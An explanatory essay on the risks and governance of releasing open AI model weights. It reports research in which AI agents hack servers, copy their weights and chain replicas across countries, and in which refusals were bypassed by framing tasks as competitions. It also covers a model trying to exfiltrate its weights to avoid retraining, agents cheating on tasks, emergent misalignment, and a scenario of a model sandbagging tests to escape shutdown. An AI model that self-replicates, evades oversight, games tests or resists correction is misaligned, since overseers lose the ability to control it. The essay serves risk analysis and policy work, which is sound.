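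#### Copying by hacking

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research had AI models hack into a computer and copy themselves onto it (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). They set up a host machine and a target machine that ran a website with a deliberate security flaw, then instructed an AI agent to break in, find a password and install a working copy of itself. The agent had to discover the flaw, log in to the target, transfer the weights, install the software to run them and check that the copy answered questions.

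The results below exclude runs in which the model refused. The closed models could not copy their own weights, so they copied those of Qwen3.5-122B.

| Model | Weights | Successful copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) |

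Some models refused often, but their refusals were a weak defence. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs against the first target. The researchers could often get past refusals by describing the task as a hacking competition or a safety test.

They also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B running on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each target had a different flaw, nobody intervened, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The final copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

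This setting was much easier than the open internet. Each target had one simple flaw, a password stored where the agent could find it, and no firewall or intrusion detection. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and made sure that machine had a suitable chip. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle for a real replicator would be finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough. But they did not train any model for the task or tailor the scaffolding to a particular open model, so higher success rates are probably possible with these weights.

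#### Copying to cheap devices

A model small enough for household devices would have many more possible targets. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports Anthropic's experiments with devices such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete many of the steps for replication but made mistakes when combining them.

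GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some of the security steps from these tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach this level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

They thought such a replicator might spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody stopped it, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. The copies would be spread over so many homes that nobody could shut them all off from one central point. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to make systems harder to infect but also to prepare for replicators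 that "are here to stay".

Other researchers have already built a prototype virus from open-weight models and a carefully designed scaffold. According to Clark, in *Import AI 467*, the virus uses the graphics chips of the computers it infects to work out how to infect more. An operator with little money could therefore get around part of the computing barrier by hijacking other people's machines. Hijacked machines are better for running copies than for training a stronger model, since large training runs need thousands of chips that can exchange data very quickly.

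#### Permanent but survivable

A replicator that nobody can remove would be irreversible, but not necessarily a critical try. Computer worms have circulated for decades without ending civilisation. A 27-billion-parameter model that spreads between badly secured servers might be an expensive nuisance that security firms fight for years.

The danger would grow if the replicators could improve. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, without being prompted to, instead of copying them from the host machine. A replicator could download a newer model the same way. Every stronger open-weight release would then be a possible upgrade for existing replicators, as long as their stolen hardware could run it. A population that was harmless with 2026 weights might become dangerous with 2029 weights, and by then people might have spent three years failing to get rid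 of it.

The strength of the evidence for a real loss of control is disputed. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the evidence, not the probability. They called the evidence on autonomous replication speculative because the two studies they found conflicted. Their review covers models only up to mid-2025, so it predates the systems that Palisade and Anthropic tested. They add that researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically, because it would be irresponsible to release a self-replicating model onto the internet.

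#### Would a model want to?

The Palisade and Anthropic experiments measured whether models can replicate, but not whether they would do so unasked. That gap matters less for open weights, because someone can give the instruction. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that one person could cause a loss of control by telling a capable agent without safeguards to "survive and spread". ChaosGPT shows that people will try this, although that attempt failed.

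A model might also develop such behaviour by itself. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had the opportunity, it tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a more ordinary way this could happen. Developers reward models for solving problems, or at least appearing to, and METR found that agents routinely cheated on its hardest tasks. A model that has learned to finish the job by any means may seize more computing power to do so. METR's report was about agents inside AI companies, but open-weight developers also train their models with such rewards.

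### Alignment can change after release

A model that behaves well when released may not do so after someone retrains it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They then asked the model a selected set of questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were clearly misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Open-weight models showed the same effect, though it was weaker.

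The flawed code alone did not cause this, since the retrained model stayed normal when the users in its training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model that misbehaved seems to have learned something more general from examples in which the assistant harmed users without telling them. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, so testing it without the trigger would have revealed nothing wrong.

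In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and in some models up to 40% of answers were misaligned. The damage can be easy to repair if someone notices it. OpenAI researchers found that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore a misaligned model.

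These models gave alarming answers in conversation but did not form long-term plans or try to escape, so the experiments are only weak evidence about how a much more capable system would behave. But the experiments show that alignment, like capability, can change after release. For instance, Apollo Research's tests of Inkling for scheming apply only to the versions it tested, not to those customers make from them.

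The number of retrained versions makes this more serious. Suppose people make 1,000 versions of a model that has reached critical capability, and each has a 0.1% chance of becoming broadly misaligned by accident. If the accidents are independent, the chance that at least one version is misaligned is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The other versions might help contain it, especially if their operators have more computing power. A closed developer that offers fine-tuning can also cause such accidents, but it can test each version and switch off the bad ones.

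### A model that hides its ability

Release would lead to disaster most directly if the model were already dangerous and hid it. Suppose a developer trains a model that recognises the tests for dangerous abilities, deliberately fails them and passes the alignment tests. The developer concludes that it is safe and publishes the weights. Within a week, thousands of people are running it, and some give it internet access without monitoring it. One copy breaks into a few servers, installs more copies there and does nothing conspicuous until it has enough resources to resist being shut down.

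Alexander acknowledges that his argument about early harms would not help here. He compares a superintelligent AI planning a takeover to the Japanese navy before Pearl Harbor, which tried not to alert its victim until it was ready. A hidden system can wait, whereas a criminal gang has to make money and so soon does visible damage. Misusers might not expose the system either, since it could fail at their tasks just as it failed at the developer's.

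There is little evidence that current models could carry this out. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but by late 2025 it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Uuk and colleagues judged it weakly implausible that the models of mid-2025 had situational awareness, which includes knowing whether they are being tested, but warn that this judgement is sensitive to how the studies are scored. Both findings are about models at least a year older than the best ones of December 2026.

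This scenario doesn't need the second premise. The developer also ran the system in its own tests before releasing it, and that first run may have been the critical try. If the model could have escaped from the company and defeated every attempt to stop it, releasing the weights made little difference.

Publication matters most if the AI is capable enough to survive on thousands of strangers' machines but not to break out of a well-guarded company. In the two-line model, D would then be lower for the published weights than for the same weights in private hands. Suppose the AI's true ability is 85, a guarded company can contain anything below 95, and the open internet can contain anything below 80. The developer could discover the deception and delete the file while the weights were private, but nobody could correct the same failure after publication, so release day would be the point of no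 return.

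## What rule for releasing weights follows from the argument?

Open weights have benefits, and one of them may be a lower risk of losing control of AI. These benefits count against the simplest rule, which would be never to publish a strong model's weights, even if publishing them could bring the point of no return forward.

### What would withholding weights cost?

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compared these effects for open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, compared with a world where nobody published them and closed models had good safeguards. In most years there might be no deaths, but in a rare year a pandemic could kill millions.

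Greenblatt put the death toll of Covid-19 at around 30 million. He thought the open models would raise the chance of a pandemic like it by somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% gives

0.001 × 30,000,000 = 30,000 expected deaths a year

To reach 100,000 deaths a year, the increase would have to be about 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than Covid-19. Greenblatt called the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are and on whether one widely reported attack would inspire others. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the economic benefits of open release were that large.

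He still thought publishing these models would probably do more good than harm, because it might reduce the larger risk of an AI takeover. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected perhaps 20% of humanity to die from takeover and other causes. With open weights, researchers outside the AI companies can retrain a model, remove its refusals and study its internal workings. The public and governments find out sooner what AI can do.

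A rough calculation shows how little these benefits would have to achieve. If takeover accounts for nearly all of the expected deaths, Greenblatt's percentages imply that it would kill about two-thirds of the world's 8 billion people, or 5.3 billion. To make up for 100,000 deaths, a year of open releases would have to lower the chance of takeover by

100,000 ÷ 5,300,000,000 ≈ 0.002%

That would take the chance from 30% to 29.998%.

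| Effect of a year of open releases on the chance of takeover | Net change in expected deaths |
|---|---|
| Falls by 0.01 percentage points | About 430,000 fewer |
| Falls by 0.002 points | About zero |
| None | 100,000 more |
| Rises by 0.01 points | About 630,000 more |

Nobody can measure a change of a hundredth of a percentage point, so the verdict depends on whether open weights raise or lower the chance of takeover. Greenblatt acknowledged that they could raise it, for example by helping outsiders make AI more capable in general. Even a small chance that a release would also bring a critical try forward would outweigh the benefits to research.

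Greenblatt did not campaign for such releases, because they would cause many deaths and their benefit was uncertain. But he thought people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against them either. He wanted developers who publish such models to filter out virology data and support the screening of DNA orders. He also said the case for release would be much weaker if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

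#### Do researchers need the largest models?

One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used the full weights of DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and had mostly worked with much smaller models, such as an 8-billion-parameter version of R1 and Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter QwQ. Developers could therefore preserve most of the benefit to research by publishing their best small models and keeping the large ones private. Small models will also take longer to become good enough to help a bioterrorist. Filtering biology out of them would affect customers less, because those who need it would use a large model anyway.

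Much later research fits this objection. Palisade's replication experiments used open models with 27 and 122 billion parameters, and researchers produced emergent misalignment in a model with only 0.5 billion. Others in the discussion expected safety researchers to use larger models as the software for working with them improved. But anyone who would accept 100,000 deaths a year mainly for the sake of research needs to show that the research requires the most dangerous weights.

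Researchers can also study a large model without anyone publishing its weights. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that a company can give them full access to a model's internals on its own machines. He warns against sending them download links, as Meta did with the first Llama model, which soon leaked.

#### Greenblatt's limits

Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful on balance once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or could replicate and adapt on their own. He also thought release would probably be bad once models could greatly speed up research into new biological weapons, though he was less certain.

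Open models may be approaching the limit on replication, since GLM-5.2 could complete the whole process in Anthropic's simplified tests of October 2026.

Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments probably wouldn't want to publish models above his limits, though they might underestimate what a model could do. A commenter thought the main way open release could lead to extinction was for a developer to make this mistake because a powerful model deliberately failed its tests. A model could also be below the limits on release day and cross them later, a case Greenblatt's estimate does not cover.

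### Competition, privacy and power

In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, technology companies argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own or paying top prices for every task. They say open weights also increase competition among companies that sell models, chips and cloud services, and let customers avoid depending on a single supplier.

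Open weights can also protect privacy. A clinic that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to another company, and it can keep using the model offline. Concordia AI and Z.AI add in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect.

These benefits are hard to value. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic value of advanced open-weight models. They cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% of countries' economic output in the long run. Greenblatt thought open release of the dangerous models would need to add between 0.1% and 1% to output to outweigh the deaths. The 2.2% is higher, but it covers all open-source software, most of which is unrelated to AI.

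Many of the benefits of releasing weights would remain if the strongest releases were limited. The letter itself recommends efficient, specialised models for everyday work and frontier-scale ones only for the hardest problems. A clinic that summarises patients' notes may lose little if the best open model is a year old.

A limit would do more damage to competition among the most advanced models and to hopes of spreading power more widely. If only a few companies or governments control the strongest AI, they could use it to dominate everyone else. The signers also warn that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Mowshowitz replies that publishing very dangerous models could itself concentrate power. Once anyone could run such a model, governments might resort to mass surveillance to prevent misuse, so he thinks people would be freer if nobody had published it.

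### How would different rules handle later gains?

Suppose two developers each want to release a model's weights. Both models score 60 in tests, and the world's defences can contain any model that scores below 90. One is a small model that its developer has already trained extensively in reasoning and tool use, and no later method raises its score above 70. The other is much larger but has had little of that training, and within two years people raise its score to 95. A good rule would allow the release of the small model and stop the release of the large one. The table shows how five rules with invented limits would treat them.

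| Rule | Small model (can reach 70) | Large model (can reach 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish if it scores below 80 on release day | Published | Published |
| Publish if its training compute is below a limit | Published | Withheld |
| Publish if it scores at least 25 points below 80 | Withheld | Withheld |
| Offer a year of controlled access, then decide | Published a year late | Withheld if the year's gains reveal the danger |
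| Give defenders a year, then publish | Published a year late | Published a year late, and safe only if defences get above 95 in time |

#### A threshold on release day

Testing models against a threshold on release day is the easiest rule to explain, and it lets developers publish weaker models freely. But it can't distinguish these two models, because it measures only what testers can get from them now. Better testing, such as OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, would reveal more of the large model's ability, but not what it might gain from methods nobody has invented yet.

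#### A limit on compute or predictive accuracy

The commenter on Dickson's post who warned about latent abilities wanted to judge releases by training compute and by how well a model predicts text. Cursor's experiment with three copies of a Qwen model partly supports this idea, since predictive accuracy gave some indication of what later training would achieve.

The compute limit has to allow for enhancements. Suppose an ordinary model becomes dangerous once its developer has used an amount of compute C to train it, and later methods will provide a combined compute-equivalent gain of G. Then

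highest safe training compute = C ÷ G

If two later methods each have a gain of 5 and work independently, G is 25 and the limit should be 4% of C. Regulators would also have to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2 did, and another improvement of that size would reduce it to 1.6% of C.

A compute limit would work even if the model deliberately underperformed in tests, because its test performance doesn't change how much compute its developer used. Regulators can also apply the limit before training begins. But it would block a large model whose developer had removed all knowledge of dangerous biology, while allowing a small model that had learned the subject from a stronger one.

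It also can't limit how much compute others add later, as Cursor's heavy retraining of Kimi K2.5 shows. A rule could count the total compute when someone publishes the improved weights, but it wouldn't cover a company that kept them private.

#### A required margin

Setting the limit a margin below the dangerous level leaves room for later gains, but using the same margin for every model is crude. In the example, a 25-point margin blocks the release of both the dangerous large model and the harmless small one, while a 15-point margin lets developers release both.

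A better rule would require a larger margin for models with more room to improve. A small model that has already had every known kind of training might need to be 10 points below the threshold, while a large model with little training beyond its main run might need to be 40 points below. Compute and predictive accuracy would then help set the margin without being limits themselves.

Concordia AI and Z.AI sort models into three zones. They would let a developer publish a green-zone model, whose risk stays acceptable even if someone retrains it for harmful purposes. For a yellow-zone model, they recommend staged release or access only for approved users. They would suspend the release of a red-zone model. They acknowledge that if later improvements move a published model into the red zone, nobody can reverse the release and others must deal with the consequences.

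They also take society's defences into account, so a model that is acceptable in a well-prepared society could be too dangerous in a poorly prepared one. This amounts to comparing E with D, but a developer would need forecasts of both. The red lines that put a model in the red zone include loss of control, even though Concordia AI and Z.AI leave it off their list of risks that open release makes worse.

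#### Staged access

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in steps, choosing at each step the most open option that the evidence supports. A developer might first let a limited group use the model through a service, then open the service to everyone while monitoring misuse. It could let approved defenders fine-tune the model and safety researchers examine its internals. It would publish the weights last, and only if the evidence supported doing so.

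Fine-tuning on the developer's servers is the most useful stage for finding later gains. Thinking Machines sells a service called Tinker, in which customers choose their own data and training methods while the company keeps the weights. This lets many more people look for improvements than any team of testers could include, and if customers unexpectedly discover a way to make the model dangerous, the company can still cut off access.

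A longer stage gives more time for new methods to appear. Suppose big jumps like reasoning training happen at random, about once every two years, and a model's weights are the best available for 18 months after its launch. The chance of at least one jump while the weights are both public and the best available is:

| When the developer publishes the weights | Time they are public and the best available | Chance of a jump in that time |
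|---|---|---|
| At launch | 18 months | 53% |
| After 6 months | 12 months | 39% |
| After 12 months | 6 months | 22% |

The drawback of waiting is that people get the weights when they are closer to being out of date. If every developer of open-weight models waited equally long, each release's successor would also arrive later, so the published weights would stay the best for the full 18 months and the chance would return to 53%. But defenders would still have gained time, and developers would have seen any jump that happened before publication.

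Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. Approved security partners tested it first, then Z.AI gave more people access through its service, and it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging the release may have given defenders a head start, but the public still got a model that could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

Thinking Machines has not decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should stop it. Without such conditions, a company under commercial pressure could go through the stages and publish the weights regardless of the evidence. Özcan and colleagues also point out that some future models may never be safe to publish, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

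#### Time for defences

A developer could also delay releasing weights while defenders prepare. Anthropic did something similar with its closed Claude Mythos Preview, giving selected organisations early access so that they could repair their software before similar abilities spread. Mowshowitz expected open models to reach that level within a year. He did not believe anyone could make such open models safe, so he thought the world would have to fix enough flaws in time or suffer the attacks.

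Waiting makes weights safer to release only if D rises faster than E. In the earlier case, E rises by 12 a year, D rises by 6 and the lines cross after five years. If the developer waits a year before publishing, people can apply that year's new methods to the weights as soon as they are out, and the lines still cross on the same date. The delay is useful only if the developer learns something from it or defenders use it to speed up their work. If defenders raise D by 15 a year, the gap grows by 3 points for every year the developer waits.

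A fixed delay is therefore a poor rule by itself. A better rule would be to wait until defenders have shown they can keep up with the particular danger. This is more realistic for a known software flaw, where they can check how many computers have received the fix, than for a new virus, where they may need years to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Where the main parties stood in 2026

In July 2026, reports that the US government might ban Chinese open-weight models alarmed much of the technology industry. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a ban and share an open letter, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signers, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI.

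The companies acknowledge in the letter that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find flaws in open models. They also oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for demonstrated harms may work for dangers that grow gradually, but it does not deal with capabilities that published weights gain later, because the harm would appear only after recall had become impossible. Mowshowitz adds that many signers have a financial interest in free models. A company that sells chips or cloud services, for example, can expect more business when customers don't have to pay for the model.

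Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who probably don't operate as legitimate American businesses. He instead wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He also called for tighter chip controls and action against large-scale distillation.

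Amodei argues that tests should settle whether open models are riskier and whether open access helps defenders more than attackers. He doubts that it helps defenders more in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defence would take years. He wants the tests to apply worldwide and thinks China might agree to them because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

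Mandatory testing would cover the developers of the strongest open weights, whom the voluntary American schemes do not cover. But Amodei does not say how the tests should allow for methods invented after release. If they measure only a model's present ability, the mandate just makes a release-day threshold legally binding. He also mentions the modular training developed by AE Studio and Anthropic, which could keep a sensitive subject out of the published weights. That would limit later gains in that subject, but not in general skills such as planning or AI research.

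Hedlin wants the US government to encourage safer open models by promising tens of billions of dollars in rewards to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. He argues that this would also help the United States and China agree on common rules, since both would then have strong open models to restrict. His proposal could deal with gains made after release if the standards required a safety margin or resistance to retraining. Without such conditions, the government would be paying developers to publish stronger weights for others to improve.

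### What governments required

#### The United States

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review of some advanced models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). The administration discussed the details with AI companies in August. It would ask for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and would exempt open models, according to Ramkumar (2026), *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*.

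Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that exempt open-weight models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply. This is the closest the plan comes to addressing later gains. A later review could affect the developer's next release, but it couldn't withdraw weights people had already downloaded. As of September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

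On September 29, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to establish for frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
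- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest

In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they are to form their safety teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

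None of the commitments reported in September or December mentions open weights. If Meta or Nvidia trained a frontier model and planned to publish it, the promised monitoring would seem to apply during training, but after publication the company could monitor only the copies it ran itself. Moonshot, Z.AI and DeepSeek, which published the strongest open weights of 2026, did not sign the accord.

Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, but these would also do little about open weights. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in an emergency. Mowshowitz points out that it effectively exempts open models, since nobody can build a kill switch for weights on other people's computers. He thinks the requirement is sensible for closed models.

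#### The European Union

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. Exceeding this threshold triggers extra duties for the developer but does not forbid publishing the weights.

According to Concordia AI and Z.AI's summary, a developer of an open model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from hackers. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open models after release. Özcan and colleagues report that it therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who build on the model.

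EU rules also partly address later gains. Someone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its abilities or systemic risk can legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. A company that retrained a model as heavily as Cursor did might qualify. This rule is useful against careless businesses, but an anonymous operator could ignore it. It also applies only after someone has changed the model, so it does not require the original developer to leave a margin.

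#### China

China's 2023 rules for generative AI apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that the rules focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities. The national cybersecurity standards committee has since recommended that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, list forbidden uses and tell people who download a model about its risks. Someone who wanted to run a dangerous system could ignore these recommendations as easily as a licence. The export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026 could restrict some releases, though rivalry with the United States is one of the reasons for them.

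In 2026, the clearest attempts to account for capabilities that models gain after release came from companies that publish weights. Z.AI worked with Concordia AI on a framework that judges a model by what others could turn it into. DeepSeek planned to require a documented safety margin for its strongest models, and Thinking Machines would keep a model on its own servers until there was enough evidence to release the weights. All three approaches are voluntary, and each company decides whether its own model has met the conditions.
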